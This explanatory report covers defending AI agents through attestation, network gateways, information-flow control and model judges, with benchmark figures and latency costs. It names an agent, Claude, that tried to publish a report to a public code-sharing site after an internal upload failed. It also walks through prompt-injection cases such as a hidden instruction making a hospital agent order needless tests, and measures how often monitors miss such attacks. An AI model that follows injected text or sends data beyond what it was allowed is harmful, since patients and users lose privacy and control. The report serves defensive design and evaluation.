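Neither manufacturer promised repairs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Keysight supports the manufacturers on the narrower point that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical access. But a hospital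 buys this protection so that it doesn't have to trust the cloud company, which has physical access to every server. The exclusion removes an important part of what the product seems to offer that customer.

A later paper, *TEE Anchor* (2026), explains that a real repair would require changing the memory encryption built into processors, and that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors, that extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. The attack used only software, so AMD can't dismiss it as a physical attack.

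An attacker can use a stolen attestation key to vouch for a machine in another building, so guarding one's own servers is not enough. A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only particular processors at sites it trusts, instead of any genuine chip. Meta added controls over which processors its system accepts. Apple goes further and also tries to defend against sophisticated attackers with physical access. It takes detailed images of server components, seals each server with a tamper switch and issues it a certificate. It also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so an attacker who compromised one server couldn't direct a chosen person's requests to it.

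These measures make sense for an honest operator worried about intruders or a rogue employee, but they offer less protection against a dishonest operator. The hospital can therefore use a TEE to rely less on a reputable cloud company's staff, but it shouldn't use one to justify sending records to a company it wouldn't otherwise trust.

### Verified identity and good behaviour

Even if nobody has attacked the hardware, attestation only identifies the program, so a verified agent is as vulnerable to prompt injection as any other. Suppose a patient's message contains a hidden instruction that leads the hospital agent to order an unnecessary blood test. The message is input, so reading it changes neither the program nor the measurement *m* that the hardware took at launch. The hospital would get the same *m* from attestation before and after the false order.

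*AI Identity* (2026) describes attestation as evidence that an agent is running specific, unmodified code in an uncompromised environment. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid digital credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. Attestation can expose the compromised model if the measurement includes it. But the paper also argues that verifying an agent's hardware isn't enough to govern the agent, and that its capabilities need attestation too.

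In their experiment, Jin and colleagues could prove that a guardrail had run, but one of those they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. The other 46% would get through with valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Users can also inspect the guardrail's code, which helps honest users verify it but lets a malicious developer look for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their system as proof of safety.

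A TEE's original measurement doesn't describe code that an agent later writes and runs inside it. Apple's servers avoid this problem by refusing to run any code that Apple hasn't approved in advance. That restriction wouldn't suit a coding agent, which is useful because it writes and runs new code. The agent could run that code in a separate sandbox, but the cloud company could then read whatever the agent sent there, unless the sandbox had its own TEE.

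*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes to attest behaviour more directly. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on high-performance computing clusters. It checks whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job, and it looks for patterns across several agents. Any system that attests actions is limited by how well it describes which actions are acceptable. AEGIS could expose an agent that opened files unrelated to its job, but it would have more trouble with the false blood test, because ordering tests is part of the hospital agent's job.

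The hospital therefore needs a TEE to protect the agent from its host and a sandbox to protect the host from the agent. Using both makes monitoring harder, however. OpenAI monitors agents' written reasoning, but a cloud company can't do that from outside a TEE that hides the agent's memory. The company can still see when the agent makes connections and how much data it sends. Any monitor that reads the contents has to run inside the TEE, as the guardrail does in Jin and colleagues' design, and the hospital has to include it in the measurement.

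The gateway to the patient records could require a fresh attestation before releasing anything, which would keep the records from an altered agent or an unapproved machine. The gateway to the laboratory would still have to check every order, since a valid signature doesn't show that the patient needs the test.

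## How does a gateway decide what to let through, and how well does it work?

A gateway can judge a request by its destination, by the action it would carry out, by where its data came from and may go, or by a second model's assessment of it. These checks catch different problems, and one laboratory order can contain several. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital agent to keep blood tests up to date for patients who take lithium. The agent reads a web page that falsely recommends a monthly thyroid test, and it prepares an order for a test that one patient doesn't need. It also copies the patient's psychiatric history into the order's notes, although the laboratory doesn't need it.

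### By destination

The simplest check compares a request's destination address with an allowlist. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a set-up in which an OpenClaw agent can reach only two websites. Its requests pass through a proxy that records each one, and firewall rules drop any traffic that takes another route.

The laboratory order passes a destination check because the laboratory is on the hospital's list. The check doesn't cover the notes or the choice of test.

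A shorter list wouldn't solve this. One of the two sites in the CNCF example is a search engine, so the agent can still read text from strangers all over the web and can put anything it has already read into its search terms. Many addresses also serve several purposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Programmers use such sites every day, so a software company would normally allow them, but the same address can be used both to send code to a team's private area and to publish it to the world.

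Even if the hospital removed every service with mixed uses, its agent would still need the laboratory and the drug guidance. An allowlist limits the places where something can go wrong, but it can't control what happens at those that remain.

#### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

A web browser's agent can't use one fixed list of allowed sites, because each task needs different ones. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google builds a new list for each task. The agent can read pages from *read-only* origins (an origin is roughly one website), and it can also click and type on *read-writable* ones.

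Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site could be on the read-only list and the supermarket on the read-write list, while the user's bank would be on neither. If the agent wants to visit another site, a gating function decides whether that site is relevant to the task. The function receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. Chrome can also hide parts of a page that come from unlisted origins, such as advertisements.

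A deceived agent could not then open the bank's site, but it could still order the wrong groceries or post private information in a supermarket review. The first version also simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them.

### By action and parameters

A gateway can also check which tool the agent calls and what values it supplies. The hospital could accept orders only for patients in the agent's care, only for tests on a fixed list, and only with an empty notes field. These rules would stop the order that contains the psychiatric history. But if the agent sent the order again without notes, the gateway would accept the unnecessary test, as a guard between two networks would.

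The values an agent passes to a tool matter more than the tool's name. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests covering ten families of policies, in which every violation uses a tool that the agent has permission to use.

Researchers often test such rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attacks are instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent, a system that applies fixed rules to tool names and values, reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with the model GPT-4o. Progent lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 79.4% to 76.3% when there was no attack, but raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% during attacks.

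*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a different gateway by replaying the correct steps for each AgentDojo task. The gateway allowed every step in 91 of the 97 tasks, and it blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals. Its success varied a lot by subject:

| AgentDojo tasks | Legitimate tasks kept | Attacker goals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 of 40 | 238 of 240 |
| Banking | 15 of 16 | 143 of 144 |
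| Messaging | 16 of 21 | 63 of 84 |
| Travel | 20 of 20 | 79 of 120 |

The travel attacks were hard to block because some involved only a calendar event or a hotel review, neither of which has a suspicious destination. The five messaging tasks failed because the user in each wanted to invite somebody whose email address was on a web page, but the gateway accepted only addresses from the user's request or the company directory. Dropping that rule would make the gateway less secure, since an attacker could also put an address on a web page. To do better, a gateway needs information about which web pages the user has reason to trust.

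### By the origin of the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may receive it. The label stays with the data as the agent works. If *R(x)* is the set of parties who may receive *x*, the rule for combining two pieces of data is:

*R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)*

A combination of two pieces of information can go only to those who may receive both. If the laboratory and the doctors may see a blood result but only the doctors may see a psychiatric note, a summary of the two can go only to the doctors. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies this rule to private records. Rewording a record doesn't remove its label, so the system can stop a paraphrase that a search for sensitive words would miss.

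#### CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind for agents is CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how the system works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside material. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside material, for example to find a date in an email. It can't call tools.
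3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Text on a web page can change a value or affect which planned branch the program follows, but it can't add a new step. For the lithium patients, the program might look up the recommended interval between tests, compare it with the time since each patient's last test and order any test that is overdue. The false web page could still supply the wrong interval. But the interval would be labeled as coming from the public web, and the hospital's policy could require a doctor to approve any order based on such a value.

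The policy would treat accurate guidance from the web the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using authenticated sources to relax such restrictions. For instance, the hospital could accept guidance digitally signed by a national medicines regulator.

Cautious labelling also causes unnecessary refusals, a problem that *Sightline* (2026) calls label creep. If the agent reads twenty patients' records before writing one order, the order may inherit the restrictions on all twenty, even though it contains data about only one.

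A gateway at the edge of the network can read the address in a request, but it can't determine from the finished text where each value came from. The software that runs the agent has to track the labels and pass them on, so the hospital would have to change the agent as well as the network.

#### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published AgentDojo results with its own tests of other defences, all using GPT-4o. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 53.6% of tasks without an attack. An agent with no defence completed 83.0%, and 57.7% of attacks on it succeeded. The figures come from separate experiments, so the gap of 29 percentage points only roughly measures how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

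CaMeL reduces task completion less with more recent models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models may be better at writing a program for data they haven't seen yet. The tests applied no policies to the labels, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. The hospital's policies could add refusals.

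In a test based on AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks on teams of agents from 12.9% to 0.2%. An extended version, which also separates outside data from instructions when one agent passes work to another, reduced it to zero.

A different design may recover some of the lost tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, which lets the part of the system that reads outside material keep using tools, but restricts those tools according to what that part has read. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their data policies. Both resisted all 105 attacks. CaMeL therefore seems to lose some tasks because of its rigid plan rather than because it tracks data.

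### By a second model's judgement

Fixed rules can't easily determine whether an action serves the user's purpose, so some systems use another model to check. After Chrome's agent proposes an action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic compares it with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content. After a veto, the agent has to find another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Chrome also prompts the user to approve visits to banking and medical sites.

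Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar judge for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something. It also withholds the material the agent has read, because that is where an attacker's instructions would be.

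The judge works in two stages. A quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. A slower check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The complete system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

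People did much worse in Anthropic's later experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a doctor would probably look more carefully at an order for a real patient. But the decline over a session is a good reason not to send every doubtful request to a person.

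A second model acting as a judge might well approve the false thyroid test, because doctors do monitor thyroid function in patients who take lithium, so the order fits the request. If the hospital let the judge read the web page, the judge could check it for bad advice, but the page could then mislead the judge as well as the agent.

### Changing a message instead of refusing it

A gateway can also remove or rewrite part of a message. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents two such filters for an assistant that negotiates with an outside company's agent.

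One filter converts the outside agent's messages into a fixed form. For example, a hotel's sales pitch becomes fields for room type, price and dates. A model does the conversion, and an ordinary program then removes any field or value that the form doesn't allow. Names become labels such as "hotel_3", so an instruction disguised as a hotel's name doesn't reach the assistant. The other filter makes the user's data less precise before the assistant receives it. For example, a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult".

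Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters against 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to extract private data from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions from 60.4% to 3.4%. They also tested each filter alone in travel planning and found that the conversion filter provided nearly all of the protection against manipulation, while protecting private data required both filters.

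The assistant did about as much useful work with the filters as without them, possibly because the filters removed distractions along with the attacks. In the travel tests that involved attempts to extract data, it covered 95.6% of the required parts of a plan with the filters and 96.6% without them.

This works because a hotel booking needs only a limited vocabulary. It would also suit the laboratory's replies, which contain mostly numbers and codes. Drug guidance is harder to reduce to a form, and a valid entry, such as "Thyroid test: every month", can still be false.

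Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried a simpler pair of filters, both language models. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends, and the Sanitizer rewrites what the agent receives to remove any suspected instructions. On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer alone reduced successful attacks from 57.7% to zero, while the agent completed 74.1% of tasks. The Minimizer alone let 18.2% of attacks succeed. With both filters, the agent completed only 58.4% of tasks, because the Minimizer sometimes removed information that the task needed.

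For the laboratory order, the Minimizer would probably delete the psychiatric history. The Sanitizer might leave the false web page unchanged, since it contains bad medical advice but no instruction to the agent.

### Combining the checks

Tran and colleagues propose a design that combines fixed rules with judgements about context. It pairs each agent with a *sidecar*, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent tries to send. A central system stores the organisation's rules where the agents can't change them, and sends the rules to the sidecars.

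The sidecar first sorts requests by type and risk. It applies fixed rules to the clear cases. For the rest, it runs a slower check based on the sender, the recipient, the information being sent, the person it is about and the purpose. The sidecar can then allow the request, remove part of it, refuse it or ask the user.

The hospital could use all of these methods on the thyroid order. The sidecar would confirm the laboratory's address, delete the psychiatric history and ask the doctor about the test, provided the agent's software had recorded that the recommendation came from the web. Answering one specific question would be much easier for the doctor than reviewing every order from scratch.

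Tran and colleagues offer this as a reference design and report no experiments on it. They recognise several weaknesses. The agent supplies some of the context for the slower check, so a deceived agent could mislead the sidecar. The design covers only outgoing messages. Filtering incoming ones is harder because a malicious sender can hide or falsify the information the filter needs. The hospital's sidecar also cannot control what the laboratory does with the data after receiving it.

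### Weak attacks and easy tasks

Flaws in the benchmarks partly explain why the best results for gateways look almost too good. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of AgentDojo's planted instructions overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attacker. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gave the agent the attacker's tools alongside its own and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped adding the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

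They also found that the attacks were weak. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, the Sanitizer stopped every standard attack, but 30% succeeded when the attacker could adapt to the defence. PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model, let 75.5% through. Weak attacks also limit tests of newer models. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so the results couldn't show whether CaMeL made GPT-5.5 safer.

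*Sapien* (2026) uses a stricter test for fixed rules. It assumes an attacker already controls the agent, then looks for any sequence of permitted actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. This measures the gateway separately from the model's own resistance to attack, as a hospital needs to do if it plans to change models.

The tasks can be too easy as well. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, which favours defences that fix the plan at the start. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that all require new decisions along the way. In these tasks, the material the agent reads also includes helpful instructions, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in.

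The table compares results on the two benchmarks, all with GPT-4o. Spotlighting marks outside text to warn the model about it, and Tool Filter starts each task by removing tools that seem irrelevant. The AgentDojo figures for Progent and CaMeL come from their developers' evaluations.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
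|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 41.7% | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Tool Filter | 73.1% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDyn but completed no tasks, because every task required the kind of replanning that CaMeL rules out. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and by the later steps was blocking almost all the useful tools. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve changes to it, did better, completing 30% of the tasks and letting 0.8% of attacks succeed.

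The hospital agent's work is probably closer to the tasks in AgentDojo. Monitoring lithium patients involves the same few steps every week, so the hospital can write the rules once. Planning holidays or fixing unfamiliar software is more like the tasks in AgentDyn, and a strict gateway could stop an agent from doing much of that work.

A guard that stops most attacks can also prevent a lot of useful work, so a buyer should ask for both the attack success rate and the task completion rate. In *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for computer security, one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 in 64 to 4, but it also reduced completed tasks from 23 in 32 to 13. Another guard let only 2 attacks succeed and kept 22 completed tasks.

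### False alarms

Even an accurate gateway will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital group's agents make 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The gateway catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

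Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 102. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the gateway catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then:

*Share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Catching every malicious request would add only one real alarm to the 99. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of the alarms to be real, the gateway could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 legitimate requests.

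Anthropic's judge wrongly flagged 0.4% of real actions and caught 94.3% of the artificial attempts to send data out. At those rates, it would catch 94 of the 100 malicious requests and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 44 would be real. That is better than one in 102, but nearly all the alarms a reviewer saw would still be false. The reviewer might start approving malicious requests too, since Anthropic's testers quickly stopped noticing dangerous commands.

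Making a gateway stricter blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. The system in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* has an adjustable risk threshold. At its strictest tested setting, it blocked 99.9% of harmful requests but also refused 89.9% of legitimate ones. At the setting its developers chose for normal use, it blocked 74.6% of harmful requests and refused 4.7% of legitimate ones.

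A gateway can raise fewer false alarms by sending fewer requests to the fallible check. Claude Code, for example, lets agents read files and edit those in the current project without consulting the judge. If fixed rules could safely clear 90% of the hospital group's legitimate requests, the 1% error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 9,999, and about one alarm in eleven would be real. This works only if the rules don't clear malicious requests too, so it suits actions that can do little harm.

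Another option is to make each false alarm less disruptive. When Anthropic's judge blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Those limits are reasonable for a programming agent, but the hospital would need to alert someone sooner if the blocked request was for an urgent blood test.

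The one malicious request that gets through also matters. If each of the 100 had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be about 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. The hospital should also limit what a single approved request can do, for example by having each laboratory order release only one patient's details.

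## What does routing agents through gateways cost?

Gateways slow agents down, use computing power, create work for staff and sometimes limit what agents can do. Checking a request against fixed rules usually adds only milliseconds, which matters little to an agent that takes several seconds over each step. A check by a second model often adds a second or more, and waiting for a person to review the request can take longer than the rest of the task.

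### Ordinary proxies and encrypted connections

Large cloud applications consist of many small services, and operators already put proxies between them to enforce rules. *SafeNom* (2026) found that adding policy rules to one such proxy, Envoy, delayed each call between services by an average of 0.16 milliseconds. The test compared Envoy with the rules on and off, so this figure excludes the delay from the proxy itself.

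A proxy needs more processing to read a request's contents as well as its address. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) compared proxies that did each on a train-ticket application running on a single machine. Checking addresses alone added a negligible delay. Reading the contents roughly tripled both the delay and the processor use, mainly because the proxy and the application each had to decode every request. The hospital's gateway has to do this extra decoding because it checks the notes in each laboratory order.

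Many companies also follow zero trust, the principle that being inside a network doesn't by itself give a program access. Services at these companies encrypt their connections and check each other's identity. *Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks* (Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues, 2024) tested such connections with a server that deliberately waited 200 milliseconds before each reply. Without encryption, 99% of replies arrived within 220 milliseconds. Building encryption into the two communicating programs increased that time by at most 3%.

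Most companies use a service mesh for this, software that manages the connections between services. At 3,200 requests a second, four service meshes added between 0.02 and 0.38 seconds to the same measure. The slowest, Istio, also read the contents of requests by default, which accounted for much of its delay. The tests are from 2024, so current versions may be faster, but both studies found that reading requests adds considerable delay. Encryption by itself added little.

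### Gateways for agent tools

A gateway for agent tools may also have to identify the agent, look up its permissions and record each decision. Many of these gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) timed a proxy that hides the tools an agent isn't allowed to use, and *Cartograph* (2026) compared calls through a gateway with direct calls. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that Alibaba runs for its cloud customers. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tried the same policy at several checkpoints.

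| Gateway | Test conditions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uppala's proxy | One machine, 1,000 requests for a list of tools, no load test | 1.5 ms (median) |
| *Cartograph* | 10 trials with a simple tool | About 5 ms |
| Alibaba's gateway (Li and colleagues) | One copy of the gateway, about 100 requests a second | 4.6 ms (mean) |
| Alibaba's gateway (Li and colleagues) | Four copies sharing the work | 16.3 ms (mean) |
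| Shaw's web proxy | One laptop | 54.7 ms (median) |
| Shaw's MCP gateway | One laptop | 91.8 ms (median) |

Each gateway's developers took the measurements themselves, so independent tests would be welcome. The figures also cover different amounts of work. Shaw's system checks each request with two policy engines and writes an audit record before it answers. These steps took 39.5 milliseconds even when the check ran inside the agent's program, so the proxy added only about 15 milliseconds and the MCP gateway about 52.

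Alibaba's gateway slowed down as more copies ran because it has to keep track of each agent's session. When a request reached a copy that didn't have the session, that copy had to fetch it from a shared store. A version that kept no sessions took about 2.8 milliseconds regardless of how many copies were running.

A gateway's location can add more delay than the rules it applies. According to *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), a typical round trip between machines in the same cloud region takes about 30 milliseconds, and opening a new connection may take several round trips. In *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026), an older version of MCP took 230 milliseconds to get ready when each round trip took 50, while a newer version that reused saved information about the server took 6.6. Over 200 calls that each required this setup, the difference would be about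 45 seconds, far more than most of the gateways in the table would add.

### Checks by a second model

A second model is slower because it has to read the request and write a judgement. *Safety Sentry* (2026) took 1.57 seconds to review each step of an agent based on GPT-5.5, and the agent itself needed 3.75 seconds a step. A smaller model took 0.15 seconds but answered only "safe" or "unsafe", so a person who received the alarm would have to work out the reason. In *Parallax* (2026), fixed rules took less than a millisecond and a model's judgement typically took 2.1 seconds. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) first tries a command in a sandbox, which adds about half a second if it then allows the command.

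Checks that involve long reasoning take much more time and computing. The monitor in *The Agent Knew* (2026) took 33 seconds per call, while the agents it watched took 6 to 30 seconds per turn. The monitor also used at least four times as much computing as the agent's turn, and over forty times as much for agents that activate only part of their model at once. The paper's alternative reads the agent's internal state and takes less than a tenth of a second. A hospital that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see that state, so the supplier would have to run the check.

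An operator can save most of this time by using the second model only where fixed rules can't decide, as Tran and colleagues recommend. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) did this and used its model judge for only 3.1% of decisions about actions. Each judgement took 1.2 seconds, but the judge added an average of 0.07 seconds per task because most tasks never needed it.

### Waiting for a person

How long a person takes to respond to a request depends mostly on whether they are already watching. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who worked alongside an agent spent about 14 to 24 seconds intervening. A doctor with a patient could take hours to notice a request.

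Code review gives a rough idea of the longer waits. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied performance fixes that coding agents had proposed to software projects. The median wait was 1.2 hours for accepted fixes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. These figures probably overstate the wait for a simple approval, because reviewing a fix is usually more work than approving one command, and an agent sometimes closed its own proposal after a week without a response. They do show how long a wait can be when nobody has promised to answer quickly.

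Software that runs agents often sets no limit on how long it waits for approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five such programs and found that four would wait indefinitely. A time limit that cancelled the request would help, but one that approved it automatically would defeat the purpose of asking.

Most of the waiting also doesn't change what the agent does. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of individual permission requests. If each request took ten minutes, users would wait about five and a half hours for each request they refused. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so asking them to approve a whole plan may save time and get more careful attention. A doctor could approve the week's list of blood tests once, and the gateway could then allow only those tests.

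### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in one task. Each call crosses a proxy that adds 5 milliseconds, 20% of the calls also get a 1.5-second check by a second model, and two of them wait ten minutes for a person. If *n* is the number of calls, *p* the proxy's delay, *q* the share of calls that a model checks, *m* the time per model check, *h* the number of human decisions and *w* the wait for each, then:

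*Added time = np + nqm + hw*

The proxy adds 1 second and the model checks add 60 seconds. The two human decisions add 20 minutes, about 95% of the added time. The next table replaces these illustrative values with low and high measurements but keeps the 200 calls and the two human decisions.

| Source of delay | Illustrative | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy or gateway | 1 second | 0.6 seconds (Alibaba's gateway without sessions) | 18 seconds (Shaw's MCP gateway) |
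| Second model | 1 minute | 7 seconds (*Agent-Sentry*'s judge, on 3.1% of calls) | 22 minutes (*The Agent Knew*'s monitor, on 20% of calls) |
| Two human decisions | 20 minutes | 28 seconds (a person already watching) | 2.4 hours (the median wait for an accepted code fix) |

The finding that the proxy adds little delay is robust. At 3.75 seconds a step, the agent would need 12.5 minutes for its own work, and even the slowest gateway would add only about 2% to that. It is less certain that people cause most of the delay, because a doctor who is already at the screen could make the two decisions in less time than the model checks take.

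The formula also assumes that the agent does nothing else while it waits. An agent that carried on with other patients while a doctor considered one order might lose almost no time. If it needed both decisions before continuing, it could at least ask for them together and wait once.

### Computing expense

Ordinary proxies use little processor time per agent when many agents share them. In tests by Bremler Barr and colleagues, Istio used about 1.7 extra processor cores to handle 3,200 requests a second, which is the traffic 12,000 agents would produce if each made one request every 3.75 seconds. Alibaba's gateway needed more processor time per request, using 85% of a two-core machine's capacity to handle about 100 requests a second, enough for around 375 such agents.

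Tokens can cost much more, depending on the gateway's design. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways. Four gave the agent a full list of tools at every turn, and three made it search for the tools it needed. When 1,500 irrelevant tools were added to imitate a large company, GPT-5.4 used 233,300 tokens a turn with the full lists and 12,600 with searching. Over 200 turns, that would be about 47 million tokens against 2.5 million, although suppliers often charge less for text that a model has already processed.

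Searching for tools increased the time per task from 21 to 30 seconds when there were no irrelevant tools, but cut it from 64 to 39 seconds when there were 1,500. A gateway can therefore save money for a company with thousands of tools. The hospital agent needs only a few, so it would gain little from the search.

The vendors' figures are less informative for second-model checks. Anthropic says its judge uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and it no longer charges users on several plans for them. It also says the judge's slower second stage costs less because it reuses nearly all the text the first stage processed.

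An agent can also use fewer resources because it completes fewer tasks. In *ActGuard* (2026), the Tool Filter defence removed tools early, which cut the average time per task from 53.5 seconds to 24.6 but also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 35.4% to 5.4%. Dividing the time by that share gives about 151 seconds per completed task without the defence and 459 with it. Buyers should compare gateways by the time and money used per completed task.

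### Lost ability

A gateway can make an agent less capable even when it doesn't block any requests. In *GatewayBench*, agents using the older GPT-5.1 completed 75.3% of ordinary tasks when the gateway listed every tool, but only 47.5% when they had to search for tools. Some invented tools that didn't exist. With GPT-5.4 the figures were 87.2% and 85.1%, so a more capable model removed most of the loss. Zheng and colleagues ran each test only once. They also didn't test agents that connected to their tools directly, so their results can't show how much ability an agent loses by using a gateway.

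In Uppala's tests of 140 permitted requests, hiding forbidden tools raised the success rate of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 73.6% to 82.1%, perhaps because it had fewer tools to mix up. The success rate of another, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 59.3% to 48.6%, although the proxy never refused a permitted call. Because the effect varied by model, an operator should test its particular model and gateway together.

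#### Working without the open web

A closed network may also cut agents off from the open web. These gateway studies don't measure that loss, because they change how the agent gets its tools but not its web access. The loss surely depends on the task. An agent needs no web access to summarise a patient's record, and a stored copy of drug guidance may be enough, but it would need a live page to check whether a pharmacy has a medicine in stock.

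OpenAI's programming agent Codex used stored search results by default as of March 2026 and let users switch to live ones, according to its documentation. The default suggests that stored pages are adequate for much programming work, where agents often look up documentation that changes slowly. It doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete with live pages.

A controlled test would give one agent the same tasks with live pages, stored pages and no web access, then report the results separately for each kind of task, because the mix of tasks could easily determine the overall result. Suppose 60% of a hospital's tasks need no web page, 30% need a page in the stored copy and 10% need a live page. If the agent succeeds whenever it has the information, it will complete 90% of the tasks with the stored copy and 60% with no web access. A travel agency that needed live pages for 90%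 of its tasks would complete only 10% with stored pages, so it could not rely on the hospital's result.

### Writing and maintaining rules

Somebody has to write the rules, and there can be many. Mostafaei and Van Liempd needed 126 policies for an application with 37 services, though they could generate them from the services' existing calls to each other. If an administrator spent fifteen minutes reviewing each policy four times a year, the reviews would take 126 hours a year. Rules for agents may need more frequent review, since agents can start using new tools or create other agents mid-task. Tran and colleagues leave the question of how to keep rules current for such agents to future research.

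When maintaining rules is annoying, people write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing certain commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. These users avoided many interruptions but gave up most of the protection. A hospital should probably have a few people maintain shared rules instead of asking every doctor to write some.

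The hospital would still have to test that each shared rule works at every gateway it depends on. Shaw ran 1,540 test cases through four checkpoints that were supposed to apply the same policy. As the tests were set up, the MCP gateway couldn't handle 1,195 of them, often because nobody had configured it to pass on the information that a rule needed. A further defect let some calls skip the policy at one checkpoint.

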